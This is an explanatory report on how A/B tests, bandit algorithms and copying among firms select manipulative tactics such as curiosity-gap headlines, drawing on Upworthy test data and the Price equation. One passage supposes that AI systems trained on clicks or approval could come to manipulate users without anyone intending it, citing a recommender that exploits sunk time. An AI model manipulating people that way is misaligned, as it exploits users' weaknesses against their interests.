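# How markets and A/B tests select manipulative tactics that nobody planned

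## Tactics, tests and what "nobody planned it" means

Publishers, shops and political campaigns often test several versions of a message on the public and keep the one that brings in the most clicks, sales or donations. Competitors then copy what worked. Headlines, advertisements, sales scripts and website designs have developed partly this way, and some of the versions that were kept take advantage of the people who see them. This can happen even when everyone involved only wanted more readers or customers.

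Upworthy, an American website launched in 2012, routinely tested its articles this way. For a story about a small girl's answer to a question about some cartoons, the staff tried four headlines. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reprints them with the share of viewers who clicked on each. A headline containing "Something Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In" drew 0.66%. "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" drew 0.83%, and a third version drew 0.85%. The best of the four, at 1.10%, ended with the words "But It Still Crushed Me". Readers had to click to find out who the headline's "she" was, what she was picking from and why it hurt.

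The editor could choose the headline without noticing any of this. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes the routine. Writers and editors drew up several combinations of headline and image, and the website's software randomly assigned each visitor to one of them. Editors watched a dashboard that showed how many people had seen and clicked each version. When they thought they had enough information, they stopped the test and picked a version, usually but not always the best performer, to show to every visitor from then on. If no version did well enough, they could write new ones and test again. Upworthy ran 32,487 such tests between January 2013 and April 2015. The surviving records include views, clicks and the editors' final choice, but not the reasons for it.

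Others have since tried to explain why certain headlines won. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), AI agents compare pairs of Upworthy headlines and propose hypotheses, for instance that words like "secret" win because they make readers curious. That may well be right, but editors had chosen the headlines more than ten years earlier, and they didn't need a hypothesis to do so.

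### Working definitions

A *tactic* is a repeatable way of influencing people, such as a headline form, a line in a sales script or a button design. Holding back the one fact a reader wants to know is a tactic. A *variant* is one version of a message or design that competes with others in a test. The line about being crushed is a variant that uses that tactic. The *metric* is the measured outcome people use to decide which variant to keep, which at Upworthy was clicks.

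An *A/B test* is an experiment that shows different variants to randomly chosen groups and compares a metric. The name comes from the simplest case, which compares an existing version (A) with a new one (B), but a test can have many more variants. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six designs for a "Find a home box" on a Microsoft property site, which earned a fee whenever it sent a visitor to a partner. The metric was average revenue per user, which the winning design raised by almost 10%. The paper lists several other names for the metric, including "fitness function", a phrase from the branch of computing that imitates evolution.

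The borrowing is apt because testing is a form of *selection*, in which variants become more or less common because of differences in their effects. Copying gives selection more to act on. A *lineage* is a series of items in which later ones are copied from earlier ones, and it can easily run from one company to another. Matias and colleagues recount that many publishers took up headline styles like those of Upworthy's most successful stories, and that in March 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". A publisher that copied the style benefited from Upworthy's tests without running any, and could know even less than Upworthy did about why the style worked. The next section shows how quickly a small advantage adds up over many rounds of selection and copying.

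Matias (2024) reports that 22% of the Upworthy tests may not have been properly randomised, probably because a web cache served one variant to everybody for a while and then switched to the next. Studies of whether a wording *caused* extra clicks should exclude those tests, although the research teams that did so found that their published results held up. The flaw matters less for selection, because the editors acted on the numbers on their dashboard and sent the winning headline to the whole readership even if it had won through a technical fault.

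*Manipulation* is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about it. A working definition is influence that exploits flaws in a person's thinking or feeling instead of giving reasons. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists guilt trips, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as everyday examples. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces a test on a story about gas drilling that shows how the definition applies to headlines. One headline offered readers a way to help keep fracking out of New York "In Under 5 Minutes". If true, that is a reason to click, and 19 of 2,639 viewers did. Another described Yoko Ono as "The Only Thing Standing Between New York" and catastrophe, and 34 of 2,734 viewers clicked. The second headline seems to work by alarm and exaggeration, but a reader who follows Ono's campaigning had a good reason to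 open the story, and single cases are often mixed in this way.

The working definition deliberately leaves out intention, though many definitions include it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes one by Susser and others, on which manipulation means influencing someone "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weak points in how they decide. On that view, unintended manipulation is a contradiction in terms, and there is nothing to investigate. The paper also describes a looser view, due to Baron, on which a manipulator need only be pursuing some aim and be reckless about the means. The report returns to the rival theories later, when it asks whether a headline's function can be to manipulate or only to sell. Until then, the definition covers only how the influence works on the person who receives it.

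### Four meanings of "unplanned"

People say "nobody planned it" about quite different situations. Four of them often come up with tested tactics, and we can call them accidental, unforeseen, left to the metric, and disowned.

A variant is *accidental* if nobody wrote it on purpose. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements, which looked more useful beside the bad results. A company that judged the experiment by those two numbers would have kept the bug. The Microsoft team worked out what had happened and argued for judging search experiments mainly by how often users come back, so this accident never became a tactic. Making a search engine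 worse is also arguably closer to obstruction than to manipulation. But a busier team might keep a similar glitch, and if it worked by exploiting users and nobody realised, it would count as an unplanned tactic.

Software can now also produce variants that no person has written. Parse.ly, an analytics company that serves publishers, announced in *from beta to launch headline testing is now live* (2025) that its customers could generate headline variants with AI, so an editor can request a headline without writing it. A manipulative tactic in such a headline is less accidental than one caused by a bug, because language models learn from text that people wrote, including some headlines that were deliberately manipulative.

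A tactic is *unforeseen* if its author wanted clicks or sales but did not see how the variant would get them. There is good evidence that the people involved often don't know what will work. Ye and colleagues took pairs of Upworthy headlines with significantly different click rates and asked people to pick the catchier one, and their answers were not significantly better than guesses. Professionals may not be much better. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign tested as many as 18 variants of a fundraising email at a time. Its director of digital analytics, Amelia Showalter, told Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), "We were so bad at predicting what would win." She was shocked whenever "something really ugly", such as links in giant type, came first.

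Failing to predict which variant will win is different from failing to understand how it works. A writer can know that a headline teases the reader and still misjudge whether it will beat a plain statement. The ugly emails are better evidence of a failure to understand than the guessing results are, because staff who expected the pretty "Donate" buttons to win presumably had no theory of why plain links would do better. Another of the campaign's successes comes closer to manipulation. The best subject line was probably "Hey", and the email director said that the lines that worked best were ones "you might see in your in-box from other people". Supporters may have opened these emails partly out of a habit they had formed with friends. If whoever wrote "Hey" was only trying out something short, they didn't foresee that it would work through this habit, so the tactic counts as unplanned.

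A tactic is *left to the metric* if the people running the test chose what to measure and nothing else. Suppose a search company sets a program to try several sizes for the word "Sponsored" above its advertisements and keep whichever size brings in the most clicks. The program settles on very small print. Users now mistake advertisements for ordinary results, although employees decided only that clicks were good. This tactic also counts as unplanned. Real systems can run with about as little supervision. For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) interviewed ten people who worked with headline tests. In one newsroom, readers saw the winning headline by default once a test ended. The system notified whoever had set up the test, but nobody had to approve the result. Writers or editors had usually written the variants, so people had exercised some judgment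 at the start.

Pop-up advertisements at Amazon are an imperfect example of an unplanned tactic. The blogger glinden (2012), who had worked there, recalled that the pop-ups won A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting customers' happiness and the company's long-run revenue. Amazon's metric didn't show this harm, but a tactic is unplanned only if nobody intended the *way it works on people*, and anybody can see how a pop-up gets attention.

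Finally, a tactic is *disowned* if the people who kept it knew how it worked and chose to ignore it. Disowned tactics count as planned. Suppose an analyst at the search company notices that users are confusing advertisements with results. She tells her manager, who replies that the numbers are excellent and leaves the small print as it is. The small print is now a planned tactic, even though nobody planned it at the start and nobody has changed the program since. Tactics that people use openly also count as planned. For example, one interviewee told Hagar and Diakopoulos that some reporters "intentionally game the system" by writing clickbait so that their headlines will win.

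A tactic is unplanned, roughly, if nobody who could have dropped it was able to explain at the time how it worked on people. A tactic can start out unplanned and stop being so once someone understands it and decides to keep using it. Showalter's team was at first shocked by ugly emails, then wondered how to make them "even less attractive", and eventually put yellow highlighting on the passages they wanted readers to look at. By then they were using ugliness deliberately to draw the eye.

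The most awkward cases involve people who never ask whether their tests encourage manipulation. Eight of the ten people in the newsroom interviews disliked clickbait or headlines that withhold key information, but they tended to regard it as a thing of the past and seldom considered whether testing for traffic might encourage it. If they had not made the connection, any manipulative headlines that came out of their tests were unplanned. Someone who suspects how a tactic works and avoids finding out belongs instead with the people who looked away. Outsiders will find the two hard to tell apart, because a company under criticism has a strong reason to claim ignorance and test records like Upworthy's don't show what people suspected. Whether failing to ask is itself a fault is a question about blame and law, which this report addresses later.

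### Two questions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of function suggests how selection could give a tactic a manipulative purpose that no person had. On her account, roughly, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why they were reproduced. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which allowed their owners to leave descendants with hearts. Nobody had to intend it. If publishers keep copying a headline form because it exploits curiosity, exploiting curiosity may be its function in the same sense, or its function may only be to get clicks. Selection may also be the wrong explanation, and such forms might recur because people reshape what they pass on in similar ways.

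The other question is whether this is a good model of what training does to an AI system. Carroll and colleagues argue that AI systems could learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, in two ways. A system may imitate manipulative behaviour in the human text it learns from, or its developers may train it to maximise something like approval, clicks or watch time, which manipulation can raise. Their example is a recommender that steers users into a long video series, which people keep watching because of the time they have already put in. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that such "emergent, non-intentional" manipulation may be a much greater threat than people using AI to manipulate on purpose.

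With both the search company's program and the recommender, people chose a number to increase and got a way of influencing users that they had not asked for, but by different processes. An A/B test compares finished variants and keeps one. *Gradient descent*, the standard method for training AI models, repeatedly changes a single model's internal numbers in the direction that most reduces a measured error. It does not need a population of competing models or any copying from one to the next.

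## How testing and copying make a tactic spread

A tactic usually starts as one of a few variants that an A/B test compares on groups of visitors that differ only by chance. The firm keeps the variant with the best result and drops the rest. Its staff then reuse the winning form in later headlines or on other pages, and rivals who notice it copy it. Rivals don't see the test results, but they can guess that a design a competitor has kept for a year probably sells.

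Firms can also copy from public collections of test results. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two. GoodUI sorts more than 600 tests into 141 patterns, and Evidoo lists 3,000 patterns for online shops. One Evidoo entry covers 23 tests that added a selling point near the "add to cart" button. The change won 39% of the time, with an average effect of 6.8%. A shop can adopt the pattern based on those two figures, without running its own test or knowing why the pattern works.

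### How an A/B test picks a winner

Most headline tests compare two proportions. In the gas-drilling test from the previous section, each headline had about 2,700 viewers. The one about Yoko Ono drew clicks from 1.24% of them and the one that offered a way to help drew 0.72%, a gap of 0.52 percentage points. Luck alone would produce some gap even between equally good headlines, and the *standard error* measures how large such gaps typically are. Here it is about 0.27 points. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens in about 5% of tests between equally good headlines. The gap in this test was 1.94 standard errors, just below that threshold.

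An editor who always picks the headline with the higher click rate will pick a manipulative one if it gets more clicks, even without intending to manipulate readers. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Yahoo's front page selected headlines by click rate. For the first hour after an article was published, Yahoo showed each candidate headline to an equal share of viewers. It then used the one with the highest click rate for the rest of the article's life.

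A firm that wants a more reliable answer needs enough viewers. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple formula:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of people who see each variant, δ is the smallest difference the firm wants to detect, and σ² is the variance of the metric, which equals p(1 − p) for a click rate p. With n viewers per variant, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, a probability known as its *power*. If the usual click rate is 1.0%, a firm needs about 6,300 viewers per variant to detect a rise to 1.5%. It needs about 630,000 to detect a rise to 1.05%, because detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

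Many firms test with far too few visitors. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer discuss a published case in which 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new web page, against 3 of 82 for the old one. The publisher of the case announced a 337% improvement, but the test would have needed 41,642 visitors per variant to detect even a 10% improvement reliably. The three had worked on tens of thousands of tests at large companies and had never seen a gain anywhere near 337%.

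Well-run tests also produce false winners, because most new ideas don't work. Published estimates put the success rate at about 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. Suppose a firm with that rate runs 1,000 tests at 80% power. It will detect 80 of its 100 real improvements. Of the 900 changes that improve nothing, about 22 will also pass, because 5% will reach significance by chance and half of those results will point upwards. So about 22% of the firm's winners are false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that the figure would be 53% with only 20% power. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* analyses 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimates that between 18% and 25% of the results that were significant at the 5% level came from changes with no effect.

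A useless tactic can therefore spread for a while by luck. Because it has no real advantage, a firm that keeps testing will probably drop it, but a firm that copies without testing may not. In 2023, a marketing journal reported that rounded buttons raised click rates by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with 1.9 to 2.8 million users each. The estimated gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

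### Tests that shift traffic while they run

Until an A/B test ends, half the viewers or more see an inferior variant. At Yahoo, 24% of headline views came in the first hour. The winners' click rates changed by 12% on average after the test, so the best headline in the first hour was not necessarily the best one later.

*Bandit algorithms* reduce both problems by moving traffic towards the better variants during the test. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide his coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far.

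Mao and colleagues used Thompson sampling, in which the software keeps a probability distribution over each headline's possible click rates. At first, every rate is equally likely. When a visitor arrives, the software draws a random rate from each headline's distribution, shows the headline with the highest draw, and updates the distributions with the results. After c clicks and m non-clicks, a headline's distribution is Beta(1 + c, 1 + m), which narrows as c and m grow. A headline with few views has a wide distribution, so the software sometimes draws a high rate for it and shows it again. This almost never happens to a headline that has done badly over thousands of views.

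Yahoo's version updated the distributions every five minutes and ran for 48 hours. In a simulation based on real traffic and click rates, Mao and colleagues found that it earned 3.69% more clicks than the old method.

Publishers can buy similar tools. Arc XP's *How Does Content Testing Select a Winner?* describes one that adds each headline's click rate to a score for how little data the software has on it, then shows the headline with the highest total. It declares a winner once one headline has held a significant lead for five minutes. BuzzFeed built a tool that tested every combination of the submitted headlines and pictures and gave the more clicked ones more exposure. According to Parse.ly's *Headline testing process*, many tests may end without a clear winner, but the software will already have moved traffic towards the leading headlines without an editor having to decide anything.

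### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose that 40% of headlines withhold the key fact, and that 1.5% of viewers click on these, compared with 1.0% for the rest. Suppose also that publishers fill the next round's places in proportion to clicks. If 100 headlines are each shown to 1,000 people, the 40 that withhold the key fact get 600 clicks in total, and so do the other 60. Headlines that withhold the key fact therefore get half the places in the next round, up from 40%.

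The odds, meaning the number of withholding headlines for each headline of the other kind, are multiplied by 1.5 in every round:

| Round | Share that withholds | Odds | Average click rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40% | 0.67 | 1.20% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.25% |
| 2 | 60% | 1.50 | 1.30% |
| 3 | 69% | 2.25 | 1.35% |

With the same advantage, a tactic that begins in one headline out of a hundred would be in most headlines after twelve rounds. Smaller advantages also add up, but more slowly. If headlines that withhold information drew only 5% more clicks than the others, their share would grow from 40% to 69% in 25 rounds.

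The *Price equation*, devised by the theorist George Price, separates selection from other sources of change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form equivalent to this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The trait z is 1 for a headline that withholds the key fact and 0 for any other, so its average z̄ is the share of headlines that withhold it. The *relative fitness* w is the number of copies a headline leaves, divided by the average for all headlines. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of the two, which is positive if headlines with the trait leave more copies on average than headlines without it. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average change in z from a headline to its copies, weighted by the number of copies each headline leaves.

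In the first round the average click rate is 1.2%, so w is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 for withholding headlines and 1.0/1.2 = 0.83 for the others. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z:

Cov(w, z) = (0.4 × 1.25) − (1 × 0.4) = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

If every copy keeps its original's trait, the transmission term is zero, and the covariance accounts for the whole ten-point rise.

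Nobody in the process needs to know what "withholding" is, because the software counts clicks for each headline and publishers fill places according to the counts. Only someone calculating the covariance has to sort the headlines into two kinds, and that person could just as well sort them by length. If withholding headlines also tended to be longer, length would have a positive covariance too, and long headlines would become more common even if length had no effect on clicks.

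Gardner emphasises that the equation is an identity, so it holds for any change and predicts nothing by itself. The forecast of 69% depends on assuming that places follow clicks and that the two click rates stay the same. The covariance in a single round can also include luck, as with the false winners above. To exclude that luck, Gardner defines fitness as the expected number of copies, averaged over the possible outcomes.

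Copies also differ from their originals. If one in five copies of a withholding headline revealed the key fact, the transmission term would be minus ten points and the share of withholding headlines would stay at 40%. If both kinds of headline drew equal clicks but writers dropped the key fact from one in six copies of the plain ones, the share would rise to 50% without selection. Nettle (2020) warns in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that a steady cultural trend can come from either selection or transmission, a possibility that a later section takes up.

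### One test, a series of tests and competing firms

A single test can only select among variants that already exist. If an editor submits three plain headlines, the test can't produce a teasing one. Hodgson and Knudsen, who write mainly about firms and institutions, call this kind of process *subset selection* in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (2006). Each cycle removes some of the variety, and the process stops when none is left.

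A series of tests can go on much longer if people base new variants on earlier winners. Hodgson and Knudsen call this *generative selection*. Imperfect copying supplies new variety for the next round. A writer who knows that a teasing headline won last week might try a stronger tease this week, and a writer who doesn't know why it won might still copy it and change a few words. Both kinds of selection leave room for human choice, as Hodgson and Knudsen point out, so whether a tactic is unplanned depends on what the people making those choices understood.

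In a series of tests, each success usually adds only a small improvement. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report that Airbnb ran 250 experiments on its search results over a year and a half, which together raised the share of visitors who booked by 6%. The average successful experiment contributed 0.3%. Only about 8% of Airbnb's search experiments succeed, so the whole gain probably came from about 20 of them. A 50% advantage, like the one in the headline example, would be extraordinary for a change to a button or a page layout, but it is less so for headlines, which can differ completely in wording. Upworthy's best headline about the girl and the cartoons drew two-thirds more clicks than its worst.

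Competition among firms can spread a tactic even if nobody tests or copies anything. Firms that happen to use it grow, and some firms without it go bankrupt. Gardner explains that the covariance in the Price equation can be split into a part between groups (here, firms) and a part within them. Suppose two publishers are the same size, and one withholds the key fact in 60% of its headlines and the other in 20%, so the average is again 40%. If headlines get places in proportion to their clicks, the share that withhold the key fact again rises by ten points. Only 1.7 points come from the first publisher gaining share from the second. The other 8.3 come from changes in the mix of headlines within each publisher.

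Selection among firms is probably weaker still, because a publisher's survival depends on much more than its headlines. Selection can also work against manipulation. Hodgson and Knudsen list a reputation for dishonesty among the common causes of bankruptcy, alongside inefficient production and unattractive products. They add that selection need not lead to improvement, so a firm's survival is no evidence that its methods serve its customers, or even the firm itself.

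### When the metric parts from the customer's interest

A click shows only that somebody opened an article, not whether they were glad they did. As long as people tend to click on things they turn out to like, a publisher that selects for clicks also serves its readers. Selecting for a measured result stops serving customers when the firm collects its reward before they can judge what they got, or when the test doesn't measure the harm, as with Amazon's pop-ups.

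Ordinary headline tests are particularly bad at detecting harm that affects all variants alike. If a reader feels cheated by a withholding headline on Monday and stops visiting the site, on Tuesday she is missing from the audience of every headline, including the plain ones. The withholding headlines still get clicks from 1.5% of the remaining viewers and the plain ones from 1.0%, so the share of withholding headlines keeps rising while the readership shrinks. In the Price equation, w is relative to the average, so a loss that all headlines share cancels out. Something similar could happen to a whole industry if readers came to distrust headlines in general.

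One of several things that can slow the process is readers tiring of withheld facts. If they do so as these headlines become common, the advantage shrinks. Suppose the click rate of withholding headlines falls steadily from 1.5%, when they fill 40% of places, to 1.0%, when they fill 70%. Their share would then rise from 40% to 50%, 57% and 62%, and level off at 70%, where both kinds of headline get the same click rate.

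Losing repeat business limits these tactics more at some firms than at others. In the original example, a site that used only withholding headlines would get 50% more clicks per view than a site that used none, so it would have to lose more than a third of its views to end up with fewer clicks. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions may notice the damage well before then, while a shop that sells to tourists has few repeat customers to lose.

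Firms can also measure outcomes over a longer period, as the Bing team did when it argued for counting return visits. To test headlines this way, a firm has to show the same readers the same kind of headline for weeks instead of reassigning them for each article. It also needs more readers, because effects on later behaviour tend to be small and doubling the precision of a test takes four times as many people. Even with about two million users or more on each site, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues could not reliably measure whether rounded buttons affected purchases or revenue, so smaller firms may have little choice but to measure clicks.

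### The phishing equilibrium

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition itself pushes firms to exploit their customers. The Cato Institute's review explains that they use "phishing" broadly, to mean getting people to do what is in the phisher's interest but not in their own. In a *phishing equilibrium*, according to a passage quoted in *Book Review* (2015), "every chance for profit more than the ordinary will be taken up", so some firm will exploit any customer weakness that is profitable to exploit.

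Suppose one publisher is the first to exploit readers' curiosity by withholding facts. It earns unusual profits, and others copy it until the extra profit is gone. By then the tactic is widespread, and a publisher that refuses to use it may struggle to stay in business. Washington Monthly's *The Invisible Scam* (2015) therefore treats Akerlof and Shiller's book as a warning about market pressure rather than about unscrupulous people. According to the Claremont Review of Books, if Akerlof and Shiller are right, markets are much harder to defend on the ground that consumers know what they are buying.

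The equilibrium argument is about where competition ends up, so it allows for both planned and unplanned tactics. Noahpinion's *Book review* (2017) summarises it as the idea that firms constantly search for new tricks and loopholes, and a trick that a company looked for is planned. But firms could reach the same equilibrium either by studying their customers' weaknesses or by running tests on clicks and copying whatever won.

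Critics doubt that the pressure is as strong as the book suggests. The reviewer for Econlib complains that Akerlof and Shiller make the phishing equilibrium "sound pervasive and unavoidable", and recalls the crude sales emails that filled inboxes in the 1990s until spam filters became effective. The filters show that firms can also make money by protecting people from exploitation. That works best when customers know they have a problem. People can see spam, but they may not notice that a headline or a page design has influenced them. Akerlof and Shiller also acknowledge that government regulation and individual "heroes" provide some restraint.

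Mark Thornton, another critic, objects that the book supports its theory with "a selective construction of events". This is a serious problem for the claim that *every* profitable chance gets taken. Examples of successful tricks can't prove that claim, however many there are, because they leave out the weaknesses that no firm has found or bothered to exploit. The weaker claim that some manipulative tactics spread because they are profitable is much easier to support. The evidence for it would be cases in which such a tactic won its tests and other firms then adopted it.

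## Clickbait headlines

Clickbait is a good place to look for manipulative tactics that nobody planned, because Upworthy's test results are public and researchers have measured how headlines at other publishers changed. A traditional headline sums up its story. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) gives the Guardian's "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt" as an example, and readers can tell from it whether the article is worth opening. A clickbait headline makes a promise but leaves out the information readers need to judge it.

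The main device is *forward reference*, a term that *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) credits to Blom and Hansen. The headline contains a word such as "this", "she" or "why" that readers can understand only by opening the article. "She Didn't Believe It When She Saw It" explains neither who "she" is nor what "it" is. Other headlines withhold much less. One from Upworthy says that a librarian refused to lend a boy books because of his skin colour, and leaves out only how "That Backfired For Her".

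The usual explanation for the appeal of such headlines is *information-gap theory*. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes curiosity as the desire to answer specific questions that have caught a person's attention. People have to know something already to notice a gap, and if they know nearly everything they have little left to learn, so curiosity should peak in between. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) cites a laboratory study in which people were most curious about a trivia answer when they were about 50% confident of their own. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, people who learned that they already knew a third of a chapter's content were more likely to read it than people who learned nothing about their own knowledge.

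### How Upworthy made its headlines

Upworthy used the curiosity gap on purpose. According to Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, one of the founders' first successes with it was renaming a video from "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby ...". The video attracted 17 million views.

Robertson and colleagues report that editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and only the most promising went into a test. An average of 4.3 headlines competed in the tests they analysed, so staff had typically rejected most of the candidates before any reader saw one. Matias and colleagues add that writers and editors tried to imagine the most influential versions possible and had no concept of a control group, so a plain summary entered a test only if somebody thought it might win.

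The archive holds 150,817 tested combinations of headline and image, which readers clicked 8.2 million times. All the tests ran on Upworthy's own pages, which many visitors reached through links on social media. Probably few of the visitors disliked Upworthy's style.

### What the winners had in common

Robertson and colleagues used the archive to test whether negative words attract clicks. They registered their hypotheses and methods before receiving the main data. After dropping tests that did not vary the headline, they had 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary, then compared headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so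 at the median click rate of 1.07%, a negative word adds about one click for every 4,000 viewers.

The paper combines the work of two teams. According to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*, they had submitted separate papers in the same week, with the same data and almost identical results. Their predictions about particular emotions were less accurate. Sad words raised clicks and joyful words lowered them, as the researchers expected. They also expected anger and fear to raise clicks, but anger made no detectable difference and fear lowered them.

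Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, took 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same story with the same picture, and examined how the one with more clicks differed from the other. Their results imply the following chances of winning for a headline that has a feature its rival lacks, if the two are otherwise alike on everything measured:

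| Feature | Chance of the higher click rate |
| --- | --- |
| "I", "my" | 56% |
| "he", "she", "it" | 55% |
| A negative word | 54% |
| "a", "an" | 53% |
| "they", "them" | 52% |
| "we", "our" | 46% |

Forward references often use "she" or "it", so the second row fits the information-gap account, although headlines about one particular person may simply be more interesting. Neither "you" nor positive words made a significant difference. For positive words, this may be partly because the analysis counted only which headline won, not by how much. Together, the features predicted the winner in 54.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Even among pairs with large differences in click rate, the best figure was 58.3%. Word counts therefore seem to miss most of what makes a headline win.

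Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested a broader set of cues from research on thinking, motivation, emotion and grammar. They first checked with human judges that their word measures captured the intended ideas, then estimated which ones changed click rates across thousands of Upworthy tests. The cues mattered overall, but earlier research and industry advice were not always a useful guide to whether a cue would raise or lower clicks, so a writer who followed the advice could make a headline worse and would need a test to find out.

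The advice to withhold information is similarly unreliable. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier comparisons of curiosity headlines with summaries. Two favoured the curiosity headlines, three favoured the summaries, and four found no clear difference. These experiments mostly treated withholding as yes-or-no, so Aubin Le Quéré and Matias scored Upworthy's headlines for concreteness, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. Across 8,977 tests, a more concrete headline gained clicks if the headlines in its test were very vague, and lost clicks if they were very concrete. An editor who kept picking winners would tend to arrive at a moderate tease without knowing the theory. The score is only a rough measure of withholding, because it reflects how easily people can picture the words, and a headline full of names and objects can still leave out the key fact.

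### Winning by being clear

Some headlines won even though they told readers more. One Upworthy headline for a story about a spoof said that a new agency wanted to get rid of our favourite superheroes, and added "I Laughed When I Saw Why". Another explained that spoofers had set up a fake agency to show how ridiculous some people are about immigrants. 0.65% of viewers clicked the second headline, and 0.41% clicked the first. The first was also more misleading, since it presented the agency as real.

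In another test that Robertson and colleagues reprint, one headline asked readers to imagine being raped at work and having their boss try to silence them. Its click rate was 0.92%, more than four times that of a headline that asked anyone who supports "our troops" for 12 minutes without saying what for. The winning headline is shocking, but it also gives readers a much better idea of the story.

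Clearer headlines also did better in tests at the Washington Post. Among nearly 20,000 headlines that the newspaper tested between March 2021 and December 2022, those with common words and a less formal style tended to win, according to The Journalist's Resource. *Reading dies in complexity* reports a follow-up experiment in which 524 participants also preferred the simpler versions. Journalists who took part in the same experiments showed no such preference, according to Nieman Lab (2024), so a newsroom that relied on its own taste could miss a change that readers would welcome. In a field test for *The curiosity effect*, readers of nine local newspaper websites likewise favoured summaries over curiosity headlines.

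A simple headline can still be clickbait. ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers* quotes a winning headline from the Post about Meghan and Harry's interview with Oprah. The headline ends "Here's why they shouldn't say too much". It is simpler than the one it beat, but it also contains a forward reference, so the test can't separate the two effects.

These studies measured only wording, so they can't show how many of Upworthy's winning headlines misled people. To find that out, a researcher would have to check whether the articles delivered what the headlines promised. The librarian headline, for example, withholds the ending, but readers have no reason to complain if the article supplies a good one.

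### What a click leaves out

Upworthy's records also contain nothing about what readers thought afterwards. The company kept daily figures for the average length of a visit, but only for the whole site, so nobody can match them to individual headlines. Robertson and colleagues therefore make no claims about how readers felt.

Other research suggests that clicks can be a poor guide to whether people keep reading. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) describes a study of over 600,000 reading sessions, in which sad language made people less likely to read on. Sad words in Upworthy's headlines raised clicks. The comparison is loose because the reading study looked at the text of articles rather than headlines, but an editor who counts clicks could easily end up favouring headlines whose readers soon leave.

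People may also click on things they would not have chosen in advance. In experiments for *Urges now, interests later*, 702 participants chose between answers to questions that gave them an urge to know and answers to questions that interested them. The urge influenced their choices more when the answer was available immediately. Kim, Sakaki and Murayama (2023), in *Metacognition of curiosity*, found that people underestimate how strongly information of no practical use will tempt them. The archive records one click whether a reader regrets giving in to such an urge or enjoys the article. Regret is some evidence that the headline exploited her, but if she enjoys the article, the headline may have benefited her.

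### How headlines changed elsewhere

Nickl and colleagues analyzed about 40 million English-language headlines. Some nine million came from the New York Times, the Guardian, the Times of India and ABC News Australia over two decades, and the rest came from news websites in 20 countries since 2010. They compared these with Upworthy's headlines and the titles of scientific preprints.

On many measures, news headlines became less like the preprint titles and more like Upworthy's. They lengthened by about a quarter of a word a year. Verbs, pronouns, question words and negative headlines all became more common. Noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", made up roughly half of New York Times headlines in 2000 and then declined. The trends were similar at outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality, although negative headlines increased more at right-leaning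 outlets.

Selection for clicks would produce changes like these. A press release, the Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, quotes Nickl as calling them "a process of cultural selection" that writers and readers are sometimes unaware of. In the paper, the researchers are more cautious and say they can only speculate about the causes. They had no click figures for the 40 million headlines, so they could not check whether the headlines that spread were the ones that had drawn more clicks.

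Headlines may also have grown longer for other reasons. Websites have room for long headlines that would not have fitted in print, and informal writing has spread online. Nickl and colleagues also cite a study in which journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, although this had no effect on clicks. A habit like that belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. Competition for attention does not always lengthen titles, either. The titles of English novels became shorter in the 18th and 19th centuries as the market grew.

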